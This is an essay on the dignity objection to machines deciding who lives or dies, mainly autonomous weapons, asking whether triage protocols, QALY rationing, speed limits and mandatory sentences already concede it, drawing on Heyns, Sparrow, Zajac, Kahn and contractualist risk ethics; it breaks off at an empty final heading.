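# Do triage rules, QALYs, speed limits and sentencing guidelines already concede the dignity objection to machine decisions?

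## The dignity objection and the charge that it proves too much

According to the dignity objection, a machine must not decide who lives or dies, because this wrongs the person affected, however accurate the machine is and even if it would save more lives than a human making the same decisions. A machine "decides" here when its output settles the matter and no person considers the case first. Critics answer that societies already settle such matters by score, price and rule, often without a computer. Anyone who accepts the objection, they say, would also have to condemn much of ordinary medicine, road policy and criminal law.

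Refusing to use a machine is easy to justify when it does worse than a human, so the hard cases are those in which it does better. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer at the University of Pretoria, describes one in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). A frightened soldier meets a stranger, cannot tell whether he is a fighter or a civilian, and may shoot at once. A robot has no life to protect, so its makers can have it move closer and fire only after the other person has fired. Heyns granted that over many such encounters these robots might save a great number of lives. He called human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low" and expected machines to meet those laws in more and more situations as the technology advanced. He still concluded that a weapon that selects and attacks people without meaningful human control should be off limits,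 even if it outperforms soldiers.

Heyns reached this position by separating whether machines can do the job from whether they should. Doubts about ability, such as whether a sensor will mistake a hunter for a fighter, may vanish as engineers improve the sensors, and someone who objects only to bad targeting will have no objection left once the targeting is good. To isolate the question of whether machines should do it, Heyns considered people whom the law of war permits soldiers to kill. Only the manner of the killing is in dispute in such cases, because nobody has made a mistake about the target.

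### Dignity as worth

Dignity in this debate means the worth that every person has simply by being a person, and that nobody earns or forfeits. The usual source is Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which contrasts what has a price with what has a dignity. Something with a price has relative worth, so an equivalent can replace it, as a new cart can replace a lost one just as good, but nothing can replace a person in this way. Kant called a person's unconditional, inner worth dignity, and he grounded it in autonomy. Ariadna Pop points out in *Autonomous weapons systems: a threat to human dignity?* (2018) that autonomy for Kant was the capacity to govern one's actions by universal moral principles, which is more than the freedom to make one's own choices.

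The dignity objection uses "dignity" in Kant's sense, to mean a worth that a man keeps in full even when he weeps and begs under fire. It does not concern composure or social standing, which people often mean by the word when they say that a patient bore an illness with dignity or that a task is beneath someone's dignity.

Most writers get from this worth to a complaint about machines through the idea of treating someone as a thing. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey collects several versions in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). Johnson and Axinn wrote in 2013 that giving a programmed machine the ability to "decide" to kill a human treats a rational being as an object. Human Rights Watch objects to algorithms that "reduce people to data points". Heyns argues that each person has a claim to be treated on his or her own full merits, as a separate and irreplaceable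 individual, and that a weapon set up in advance to respond to its surroundings in a generic way cannot do this. In his view, a person must consider whether force is really necessary in the particular case.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gave the objection its most quoted wording in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), where he wrote that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". He bases this on the need to preserve dignity, as well as morality, justice and law. Kahn (2022), who calls the position "Prohibitionism", credits it with intuitive premises and clear policy implications. The year after Asaro's article, Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, took a similar view in a report to the Human Rights Council. According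 to the report's summary, robots "should not have the power of life and death over human beings". A synopsis by the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2013) reports Heyns as holding that if it is wrong in principle for machines to make this decision, "no other consideration can justify the deployment", however technically competent the machines are.

The dignity objection arose over weapons, and talks on a treaty about them remain unfinished in late 2026. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and left its legal nature open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the states did not commit to the binding rules that the UN Secretary-General and many countries had sought.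 The convention works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement.

Heyns himself extended the objection to medicine and the courts. He asked why, if machines may kill, they should not also make almost any other decision, including judicial rulings and decisions about euthanasia and the distribution of resources. He suggested that even if lawyers could not tell a computer's judgments from a human judge's, people would still regard justice as something a computer cannot dispense. According to Sharkey, Asaro's argument is equally broad, because Asaro thinks that law in general requires a human being to weigh the evidence, consider other interpretations and reach an informed opinion.

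### The consistency argument

An argument proves too much when its premises would also establish something plainly false. For example, if a medical treatment were wrong because it is unnatural, wearing spectacles would be wrong too.

Pop made an early charge that the dignity objection proves too much. She argued that if dignity rests on self-determination, an autonomous weapon violates it by injuring or killing people against their will, but so does a drone with a human pilot or an ordinary air strike. She could find no argument in the literature that singled out the autonomous weapon. She also considered Jeremy Waldron's view of dignity, on which every human being now holds the high rank that once belonged to nobles. On that view, being killed by a lower-ranking entity might be an insult to a person's rank, but then so might being killed by a virus, which is absurd.

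Neither half of this is decisive. Nobody deploys a virus in the ordinary course of illness, whereas people do choose to hand a decision to a machine, and the objector can say that the insult lies in their choice. As for the air strike, Heyns would answer that a human being considered whether to launch it. That second answer is important, because it moves the complaint away from killing as such and onto the absence of anyone who considers the case. The consistency argument starts from there. It points to practices in which nobody considers the case and no machine is involved, and which hardly anyone wants to abolish:

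1. If the dignity objection is sound, it condemns every practice that settles who lives or dies by general criteria without individual judgement.
2. Triage protocols, QALY rationing, speed limits and mechanically applied sentences are such practices.
3. Those practices are permissible.
4. So the dignity objection is unsound.

General criteria are set before the case arises. Individual judgement means a decision by someone who considers the particular case and may depart from those criteria. Mechanical application means that whoever applies the criteria has no power to depart from them.

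The four practices are ordered here from least to most like a machine deciding about a person. A speed limit sets how fast everyone may drive on a road, which affects how many people die there. QALY rationing compares treatments by cost per quality-adjusted life year, a year of life multiplied by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. A triage protocol is a written procedure for ranking patients when there is not enough treatment for all. A mechanically applied sentence is a punishment that the law sets for an offence and the judge cannot change.

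The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the three premises must accept the conclusion. Suppose the objection is sound. By premise 1 it condemns every practice of the kind described, and by premise 2 the four practices are of that kind, so all four are impermissible. But by premise 3 they are permissible. This is a contradiction, so the objection is unsound.

The proof needs only one of the four practices. If speed limits alone settle who lives or dies without individual judgement, and are permissible, the contradiction follows. The objector must therefore answer all four examples, though the answers can differ. A person can also accept (4) and still oppose autonomous weapons on other grounds. Sharkey lists some, including the weapons' inability to follow the laws of war and their effect on the likelihood of war.

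Premise 1 goes further than either Asaro or Heyns did in print, but their reasons may commit them to more than they said. Asaro's duty concerns the use of lethal force, and Heyns put self-driving cars in a separate class because their designers mean them to avoid harm, while a weapon's designers mean it to kill. Yet as Sharkey reports it, Asaro's duty forbids delegation to unsupervised machines "or automated processes", and a printed scoring table that a clerk must follow is arguably one of those. Heyns supplies better evidence. To explain what is wrong with autonomous weapons, he compares them with the mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature orders judges in advance to impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria. That penalty involves no computer, but he objects to both because somebody settles a death beforehand, in general terms, and nobody then looks at the person concerned.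 A critic could arrive at premise 1 by generalising from that objection.

Premise 2 fits its examples imperfectly. A speed limit affects how many people die but does not select who dies. Most fixed sentences are prison terms, and among these sentences only a mandatory death sentence strictly decides who lives or dies. To include prison terms, the critic has to widen the premise to cover other grave decisions. Heyns could hardly object, since he thought it unthinkable for a computer to have the final say even over imprisonment.

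### Four replies

An objector can deny premise 1 by finding a difference between the machine and the four practices, and there are many. A weapon kills, whereas a hospital that runs out of beds lets people die. A targeting program selects one man, whereas a speed limit spreads a small risk over everyone. It is harder to find a difference that matters morally and also covers every machine decision the objector opposes. If the wrong lies in killing, for example, a program that allocates ventilators does not commit it, and the objection applies only to weapons, where it started. An objector who also wants to keep machines out of hospitals needs some other difference, presumably one that concerns machines as such.

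An objector who denies premise 2 holds that the practices do contain judgement, either because a doctor may have authority to override the triage score or because officials deliberated before they set the speed limit. The second reason is risky for the objector, because people also deliberate before they release a machine. Heyns accepted that when an operator sends an autonomous weapon into an area with no civilians, the human has already taken the decisions about whom it is lawful to hit, "albeit from the 'wider loop'" of control. He added a condition about how close in time the human decision is to the attack, at least for weapons that recognise a particular face. Without some such limit, prior judgement would excuse both the speed limit and the weapon.

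The critic argues that the dignity objection fails because the practices are acceptable. A bolder objector denies premise 3 and argues that the objection shows the practices were never acceptable. This position is easy to accept for the mandatory death penalty. Heyns already regarded that penalty as a violation of the right to life, and he could cite the UN Human Rights Committee in support. The position is less easy to accept for speed limits, because it is hard to imagine what individual judgement about each future road death would consist of.

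The remaining reply treats dignity as a consideration that others can outweigh. The proof works only if "condemns" means "shows to be impermissible, all things considered". If a decision without individual judgement instead does the person some wrong that a large enough benefit can justify, then triage by score might wrong each patient a little and still be the right policy in an epidemic, and premises 1 and 3 no longer conflict. Sharkey's position is partly similar. She accepts that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity, holds that they are "not unique in this respect", and advises opponents to combine several kinds of objection. But anyone who gives this reply has to abandon the 2013 report's claim that no other consideration could justify the machines. If lives saved can outweigh the wrong, then Heyns's robot that holds its fire until someone shoots at it may be permissible, and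 the objector has to say how many lives it would have to save.

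## What exactly the objection condemns

Whether the dignity objection also condemns triage protocols and speed limits depends on what is wrong with letting a machine decide. Opponents of autonomous weapons have given four answers: the machine treats its victim as an object, nobody deliberates about the particular case, no agent who understands death stands in any relation to the victim, or the victim has no chance of mercy. Heyns draws on all four in a single article. Because these are different complaints, a practice that one of them rules out may be acceptable to someone who holds another.

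### Treating a person as an object

Heyns compares the autonomous weapon's victim with the victims of slavery and rape, whom the perpetrator values only as instruments, and with the victims of many massacres, whom the killers do not value at all. He thinks the point is even clearer for bystanders whom the weapon kills while attacking somebody else. Johnson and Axinn, whom Pop quotes, stress that although machines sometimes kill people by accident, somebody has deliberately programmed an autonomous weapon to kill.

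This reading combines two complaints. The first, about information, is that the software represents a person as numbers, or as what Human Rights Watch calls data points. The second, about purpose, is that whoever uses the weapon regards the person as an obstacle to clear away.

The complaint about reducing people to data applies to many human practices. A triage score describes a patient by a few measurements, and a QALY calculation describes a group of patients by a weight for their health. A nurse who adds up the score by hand reduces the patient to data just as much as a computer does. If reducing people to data is the wrong, it is not specific to machines or to killing.

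In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) answers the complaint about purpose by arguing that human soldiers treat their enemies in the same way. A soldier fires at an enemy because the enemy is a threat, and nothing else about him can make a difference while the threat lasts. A robot might even have to do this less often, since it can take risks to capture people. This reply seems right about fighters, but it does not apply to bystanders or to patients waiting for a ventilator, because they threaten nobody.

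Bystanders are also a problem for Heyns's argument, however. Under the rule of proportionality, a commander must compare the harm an attack will probably do to civilians with the military advantage it will bring. A human officer who follows this rule weighs a bystander's death against that advantage and may lawfully go ahead. If this weighing treats the bystander as an object, then human officers treat bystanders as objects when they obey the law of war.

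*Crimes of dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, argues that these weapons dehumanise both the people who kill and the people who die, and that authorisation and routine make this worse. But hospital committees and prison services also run on authorisation and routine. If the argument is sound, as it may well be, it gives us a reason to worry about them too.

### Deciding before the case arises

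Asaro's case for human deliberation, as Heyns reports it, rests on the principle that nobody can delegate a power he does not have. People have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds to the decision, so they cannot give that authority to a machine. A death that results from a machine's decision is therefore "arbitrary" in the legal sense, even if the victim was a lawful target. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) describes how sensor processing removes human deliberation. It determines the object, time and place of the attack, so no person takes part in deciding "who or what force will be used against".

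In Heyns's version, the objection is to when the decision is made. Whoever develops a targeting program or switches on the weapon decides to kill people "in advance, in the abstract, and based on hypothetical scenarios", and cannot have in mind the circumstances in which the weapon will fire. He makes the same complaint about the mandatory death penalty and about a German law that allowed the Minister of Defence to authorise shooting down a civilian airliner in an attack like that of 11 September 2001. The Federal Constitutional Court held the law unconstitutional in 2006, partly because shooting down the plane would violate the dignity of those on board. Heyns faults the law partly because the legislature had decided, for a hypothetical case, that a certain category of people may be killed.

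The German example fits his argument badly. The law left the minister to decide about each particular aircraft when the situation arose, so somebody would have considered the case. If a general permission like that already counts as deciding in advance, the law of war is open to the same complaint, because it lets commanders attack people based on their status or conduct without showing that any of them poses an immediate threat.

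Heyns thinks the deliberation can come anywhere in the chain of decisions that leads to an attack, and need not come before every shot. He imagines a senior enemy commander in a building with civilians, and a weapon that can enter the building and attack only him. Heyns thinks humans could keep meaningful control here because a human has picked out this man, the space is confined, and the weapon will strike soon after its release. Elsewhere in the article he is more permissive, and can foresee the requirement being met even if people only write the program, provided they have a real opportunity to override it.

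The two standards give different results for triage. A protocol that lets a doctor overrule the score would pass the generous standard, and so would a weapon with an abort button that someone has time to press. The stricter standard requires a human being to pick out the individual, as in the case of the building. Every triage protocol fails it unless a doctor reconsiders the result, because the committee that writes the protocol does not know who the patients will be. A speed limit fails both standards, because nobody picks out the people who will die and nobody could step in to spare them.

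Zając objects that it is a contradiction to call a process arbitrary if it reliably produces the decisions the law of war requires. Such a process must be sensitive to the considerations behind the law, so in his view the worry about arbitrariness is really a worry about mistakes. I don't think this answers Asaro.

A guilty man convicted without a hearing would still have a legitimate complaint, even though the verdict was correct and whether or not a computer was involved. A statute, a standing order or a printed table can also settle a case that nobody has looked at, so this reading of the objection leads most directly to premise 1 of the consistency argument.

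### Artillery, machine guns and cruise missiles

Critics first argued that the objection proves too much by pointing to other weapons. Pop's version was that every weapon harms people against their will. Saxton (2016), in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, asks whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the trenches of the First World War died with much more dignity than soldiers whom an autonomous machine gun might kill in a future war. He asks the same about artillery rounds and improvised explosives. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher grants that machines cannot comprehend the value of human life, but sees no reason why this should matter to people who would otherwise face manned bombers. For them, he writes, it is "a matter of indifference" (quoted in Lim 2019, *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*).

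Deane-Peter Baker, in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, finds no convincing explanation of how autonomous weapons violate dignity in a way that others do not. His main point concerns weapons that can switch between autonomous and remote control, which armed forces will probably prefer. An outsider who sees such a weapon kill someone will not know which mode it was in, so we would have to say that it may have violated the victim's dignity but that only the person at the switch knows. Baker accepts that a hidden violation is still a violation, as when nobody ever catches a peeping Tom, but he thinks hidden violations are an uncomfortable basis for regulating war.

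Some of these comparisons do not answer the objection. Heyns agrees that a rocket kills in the same way whoever launches it, but he objects to how the victim was chosen. A machine gunner in 1916 aimed his gun and could have stopped firing. The fact that victims may not care does not settle the matter either. Lim, who rejects the dignity objection, gives the example of *The Truman Show*, a film in which producers humiliate a man who feels no humiliation because he does not know that his whole life is a television programme. Weapons that kill people whom nobody has seen make a better comparison, and an opponent of autonomous weapons has examined them in detail.

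### A relationship between killer and victim

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) uses Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972) to identify a wrong that would remain even if a robot could reliably tell fighters from civilians. Nagel held that anything we deliberately do to someone must be "aimed at him as a subject". The act should express an attitude to the person and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise himself as its object.

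Nagel did not mean this to rule out killing in war. On Sparrow's interpretation, a soldier who asks whether the man in front of him is a civilian acknowledges the man's humanity by granting that he might have a right not to be attacked. This is so even if the soldier then finds that the man is a fighter and shoots him. When an autonomous weapon launches the attack, nobody seems to stand in this relationship to the victim or to decide whether he should live.

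Other writers require certain mental capacities of the killer. Bonnie Docherty, writing for Human Rights Watch in 2018, held that one must truly understand the value of a life and the significance of its loss before taking it. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser compared the autonomous weapon with a sociopath who joins the army. They argued that sending him to fight would be morally troubling even if he followed every rule of war, because he could not act for moral reasons. They thought other considerations could outweigh this one.

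Zając replies that we are uneasy about the sociopath because we suspect he will eventually break the rules. If we were certain that he would not, we would hardly tell him to stop defending his country. Zając also doubts that more than a tiny fraction of soldiers in just wars have ever met Docherty's standard. In his view, enemies have rights over how soldiers treat them but not over how soldiers think of them.

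Lim adds that battle is arguably the worst place to expect such reflection. He cites an American helicopter gunner in Iraq who in 2007 mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people. An objector can answer that the gunner, unlike a machine, was at least capable of understanding what he did. But if he did not use that capacity, it is hard to see how it benefited the people he killed.

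Sparrow is more worried that the robot may be only a tool, in which case the relationship holds between the victims and the officer who sends it out. The officer does not know whom it will kill, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, so the victim's identity is not even fixed when somebody lays the mine. If these weapons allow a relationship of respect, Sparrow sees no clear reason why an autonomous weapon should not. He notes that many people are uneasy about mines and long-range killing, so the comparison may count against the older weapons. Still, the ethics of war has not decisively ruled out all of them, and it might seem unfair to reject the robot alone.

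One possible reply is to deny that the robot is a tool. The more complex the decisions its advocates say it can make, the harder it is to believe that it simply carries out the officer's intention. Sparrow has used this argument elsewhere, but he doubts that it covers every case, because some weapons now under development probably have no agency at all.

Sparrow answers that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for him. What counts as mutilation varies between societies and over time, but the duty to treat the dead with respect is much more stable. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots with a licence to kill, and he takes it to show that most people see the use of such robots as deeply disrespectful. On this view, the officer does have a relationship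 with the victims, but a disrespectful one. This holds even if the robot fires the same missile as a manned helicopter, because the officer's weapon is the whole robot, not just the missile.

Sparrow admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than their critics might like, though he thinks it strong enough to support a treaty. His evidence is also thin, since people may oppose these weapons because they expect them to malfunction or to make war more likely.

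He can easily use convention to answer the consistency argument. If triage by score does not express contempt in our society, it does not violate dignity in this way, and the objector can oppose the robot while accepting the protocol. But the objection now depends on public opinion. If people got used to robots that kill, as they got used to artillery, the disrespect would disappear. Someone who believes that the machine wrongs its victim regardless of what people think cannot accept that.

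Without the appeal to convention, Nagel's requirement condemns much more than robots. Officials who set a speed limit have no attitude towards the particular people who will die on the road, and a committee that writes a triage protocol never meets the patients. A judge who passes a mandatory sentence faces the defendant, but the judge's attitude cannot affect the punishment.

### The chance of mercy

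Heyns's last complaint is that a machine leaves its victim without hope. Until now, he argues, an attack had to be lawful, and a human being had to think it warranted in the particular case. Autonomous weapons remove the second requirement. His example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a badly damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. Heyns concedes that many people under attack have no real chance of appealing to anyone, but says that war has never excluded the possibility completely. He thinks losing it would affect everyone who knows that a machine might one day kill them.

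Zając considers this the only dignity argument that does not turn out to be an argument of another kind, and he thinks it is far too weak to justify a ban. He defines mercy as sparing an enemy whom one may lawfully kill. He describes how General Grant, during the Confederate evacuation of Richmond in 1865, saw enemy troops escaping over a bridge and did not have the heart to turn his artillery on them. Grant expected to capture them soon, but his mercy harmed other people, because the men he had spared fought his own soldiers for another week, in some of the most desperate fighting of the war. During that week he worried that they would escape and become guerrillas.

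Unlike Grant, a private doesn't know the strategic situation and has no authority to put fellow soldiers at risk. Zając therefore expects mercy by ordinary soldiers to do more harm than good on average, if their side is fighting a just war. Saxton regards mercy as admirable but not always a duty, especially when it endangers one's own troops.

Children are the hardest case for Zając. He retells a story from Paul Scharre's *Army of None* about a small unit that was watching a village when a six-year-old came to spot for the Taliban. The soldiers never considered killing the child, although letting the child go exposed them to attack by a much larger force. Zając answers that commanders can give autonomous weapons stricter orders wherever they expect child soldiers, and that the machines can go to much greater lengths to capture children because no friendly lives are at stake. He also predicts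 that armies would stop sending conscripts and children against robots because it would be futile, but this is a guess about how desperate commanders will behave.

Even if Zając is right about the balance of good and harm, Heyns can say that he was describing what the victim loses. Nobody has a right to mercy, but a person might have a right to the chance of it, just as a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a right to have somebody read the request. Heyns must want more than the chance, however. An engineer could program a weapon to spare one lawful target in a hundred at random, and the victims would still have nobody to plead with. So the mercy argument seems to depend on the relationship that Nagel described, and it has the same problem with cruise missiles. Nobody can plead with a missile in flight. The officer could have decided not to launch it, but an officer can also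 decide not to send out a robot.

Outside war, any rule that allows no exceptions leaves no room for mercy. A defendant's pleas can't change a sentence that the judge has no power to reduce, and a family's pleas can't help a patient whose triage score is too low if the doctors must follow the score. Speed limits are different because nobody on the road is at the mercy of the officials who set them.

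### Kahn's test

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, who thinks that dignity can sometimes favour the machine, turns the difficulty into a test. Anyone who wants to prohibit autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity needs a property P that meets two conditions:

1. All autonomous weapons have P, and nothing else does.
2. P is always inconsistent with human dignity.

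Kahn observes that opponents of these weapons have struggled to agree on such a property. Either condition is easy to meet without the other. "Being an autonomous weapon" trivially meets the first, but saying that this property always violates dignity just repeats the objection. Lim makes a similar criticism of the claim that whoever dies by an autonomous weapon dies disrespectfully. He argues that adding that the weapon is not human doesn't help until someone names a capacity that humans have and explains why it matters. "Treating people as worthless" plausibly meets the second condition, but humans do that too.

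The first condition is stricter than it needs to be. An objector who thinks that landmines also violate dignity can accept a property that mines and robots share, but not one that also belongs to practices the objector approves of. A fairer test would require that every machine decision the objector opposes has P, that no human practice the objector accepts has P, and that having P is enough to violate dignity.

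Representing people as data fails this test for anyone who accepts triage scores, and so does deciding in advance, at least where doctors cannot override the score. The lack of an agent who understands death, or who could show mercy, looks more promising. Suppose, though, that a hospital clerk must follow a printed protocol and give the last ventilator to the patient with the higher score. The clerk knows what death is and may pity the patient who loses. If the clerk's presence is enough to prevent a violation of dignity, a hospital could make a machine acceptable by hiring someone to announce its decisions and carry them out. Otherwise, the printed protocol violates dignity too.

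The objector faces a dilemma. A broad reading of the objection, such as that nobody deliberated about the case, explains why the patient has a complaint, but patients under many accepted rules have the same complaint. A narrow reading, that a machine decided, avoids condemning those rules. But two patients could lose a ventilator under the same protocol, with the same score and no possibility of appeal, where a clerk added up the first patient's score and a computer added up the second's. The objector has to explain what wrong the second patient suffered that the first did not.

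## Speed limits: deaths that fall on no one in particular

A government that sets a speed limit also roughly determines how many people will die on the road. At 20 miles per hour almost nobody would die on a motorway, but a journey would take more than three times as long as at 65. Every country that allows the higher speed accepts some deaths in exchange for shorter journeys.

### Pricing a small risk

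Economists make this exchange explicit with the value of a statistical life, the sum a government treats as worth spending to prevent one expected death in a large population. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year. On average, one will die. If each would pay $1,000 to remove the hazard, together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of one statistical life. Dividing what one person would pay by the risk removed gives the same figure: $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million.

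The current American figure is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose table of values now runs to 2025. If engineers expect a crash barrier to prevent three deaths, officials count $42.6 million as a benefit and compare the barrier's total benefits with its cost.

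The calculation summarises what people will pay for small changes in risk. It doesn't imply that anybody should agree to die for $10 million, and hardly anybody would. An older method came closer to pricing people. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* describes how evaluators multiplied the number of lives a programme would save by the value of a life, usually calculated from lifetime earnings. By that measure, a programme that saved only pensioners would be worth almost nothing. Kant's contrast between price and dignity is a strong objection to the earnings method. It is a less clear objection to the newer one, because a man who buys cheaper tyres accepts a little more risk without putting a price on himself.

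### From 55 to 65 miles per hour

In 1974 Congress set a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstate highways, and forty did so at once. In *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (2004), Ashenfelter and Greenstone used this change to work out how much saved travel time the states had accepted in return for each additional death.

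Comparing fast roads with slow ones would not have shown how speed affects deaths, because people slow down where driving is dangerous. In a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), the two economists report that speed and deaths look almost unrelated in such comparisons. They therefore used only the speed differences that the new law caused. They had usable data for 21 of the states that raised the limit, and compared them with the seven that kept it at 55. They also compared rural interstates with urban interstates and other main rural roads, where states could not yet raise the limit. A hard winter affects all of a state's roads, so this second comparison helps separate the effect of the weather from that of the law.

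Drivers went about 2.5 miles per hour faster under the new limit, and the fatality rate rose by roughly 35 per cent. For every additional death, drivers saved about 125,000 hours. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, this time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third. Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat the figure as a ceiling on what the states thought a life was worth, since a state that valued a life more highly would have rejected the new limit. They assume that legislators knew how many people would die and wanted what a typical driver wanted. If the legislators underestimated the deaths, we can infer little about their values from the figure.

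The Department of Transportation had adopted a value of $2.5 million per statistical life in 1993, according to *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Gribbin, 2008). By that standard, the states made a bad bargain. It also looks bad when measured in time, because the 125,000 hours saved per extra death is only about fourteen years, and many people who die on the road would have lived much longer than that. But those fourteen years were spread across a great many drivers, each of whom saved about seven and a half minutes for every extra one-in-a-million chance of death.

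Some researchers doubt that the states exchanged lives for time in 1987. Lave and Elias point out that the higher limit let highway patrols move officers from the interstates to other roads and other safety work, so statewide deaths could have fallen even if interstate deaths rose. But later increases look harmful. In *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, Farmer (2019) associates each rise of 5 miles per hour in a state's maximum with an 8.5 per cent higher fatality rate on interstates and freeways between 1993 and 2017. The consistency argument does not depend on the dispute about 1987, because any government could save lives by lowering its limits further and chooses not to.

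### Schelling's distinction

An objector can reply that a machine that decides who lives or dies picks out a particular person, which a speed limit does not do. The contrast goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the term "value of a statistical life" in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). He imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. The public would flood the post office with coins for her. But if newspapers reported that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate and slightly more patients would die, few people would weep or donate.

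Schelling was describing how people react, and those reactions could be mistaken. The patients who die because a tax wasn't raised are as real as the girl. Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, argues that Schelling turned from lives to risks hoping to avoid the moral difficulty of valuing life, but only made it worse. Anyone who excuses speed limits because nobody knows the victims' names therefore needs to explain why that matters.

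A utilitarian can say that enough saved time outweighs a death, but a defender of dignity thinks that no number of small conveniences is equivalent to a person. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism suits a defender of dignity better. It holds that an act is right if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject, and that each person may object only to what a principle does to him or her. So a million people who would each lose a few minutes cannot combine their complaints against one person who would lose her life.

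### Everyone's prospects, and someone's death

This seems to forbid driving altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who has benefited all his life from driving, his own and other people's, until a driver who has done nothing wrong kills him while he is walking his dog. He loses more than anyone would have lost if driving had been banned. Allowing driving was good for him ex ante, judged by his prospects before the outcome was known, but terrible for him ex post, judged by what happened. Whether he has a complaint depends on which of these judgments we use.

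Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case that Rüger (2018) discusses in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about a thousand will die. Suppose we cared only about one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine gives her 8 for certain, while the second has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. So we should choose the second for Ann. The same calculation holds for every other child, and we can tell each of them, including those who will die, that we did what was best for that child given what we knew.

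The drivers' case is similar if the time they save is worth more to them than avoiding the risk. That will be true of many speed limits but is doubtful for the 1987 increase. At the federal value of $2.5 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death is valued at $2.50, while the seven and a half minutes saved were worth about $1.54. Frick's argument can therefore justify a limit well above walking pace, but not every limit a legislature might choose.

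*Ex ante and ex post contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) retells Sophia Reibetanz's example of a field with one unexploded mine, which one of the hundred labourers about to till the field is certain to hit. You can clear the mine without setting it off, but you will catch pneumonia in the bad weather. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for you. Judged ex ante, by what each person can expect beforehand, each labourer has only a 1 per cent chance of the greater harm. Each therefore has a complaint a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine where it is. Reibetanz thinks this is wrong, because we already know that somebody will be hurt, and not knowing who gives us no reason to discount that person's injury.

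Rüger tries to show that the discount is arbitrary. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones, disfiguring the people inside and lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, you must save her under contractualism. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is where. Each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should now let him kill the one hostage. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make such a difference.

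His objection is persuasive, but the ex post view has serious problems of its own. It favours the vaccine that paralyses a million children, and James (2012) notes in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that it makes the risks of most public policy hard to justify. A dignity objector who adopts it to condemn machine decisions would have to condemn ordinary road traffic as well.

The ex ante view is harder to defend for other rules. Scanlon's example, which Suikkanen also retells, is a rule that selects a few people at random and forces them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the experiments produced enough cures, the rule might improve everyone's prospects, yet it would plainly be wrong. Eventually somebody would have to restrain a particular woman who is begging to go home, and telling her that the scheme was in her interest last year would not help. A speed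 limit never requires anyone to do this to a driver, which may be why we find it so much easier to accept.

Even the victim of an acceptable risk may be owed compensation. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If they should, then Bob's family still has a claim, even though he accepted the bargain and nobody was wrong to allow driving.

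### Sharing the risk

Road users also impose risks on one another and gain from doing so. Drivers who travel at 65 endanger each other, but they all get home sooner. In 1972 the American legal theorist George Fletcher based an account of accident law on this reciprocity. He argued that victims can claim compensation when they are harmed by risks greater than those they impose in return, while the ordinary risks of living among other people more or less cancel out.

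Almost everyone on a rural interstate is in a vehicle, so the risks people impose on each other are nearly reciprocal. They are less so in a town, where a child walking to school poses no comparable danger to the drivers who pass her. She still benefits from traffic, because lorries bring food to the shops and an ambulance would come if she needed one, but she benefits less than a commuter does and is more likely to die if a car hits her.

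Reciprocity explains why Bob was not simply sacrificed for other people. It would also help justify a triage program in a public hospital, since anyone in the city might need a ventilator and everyone benefits if the program saves more patients. By contrast, an army that sends in autonomous weapons puts nearby villagers at risk for a war from which they may gain nothing, but so does an army that sends in artillery.

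### When software runs

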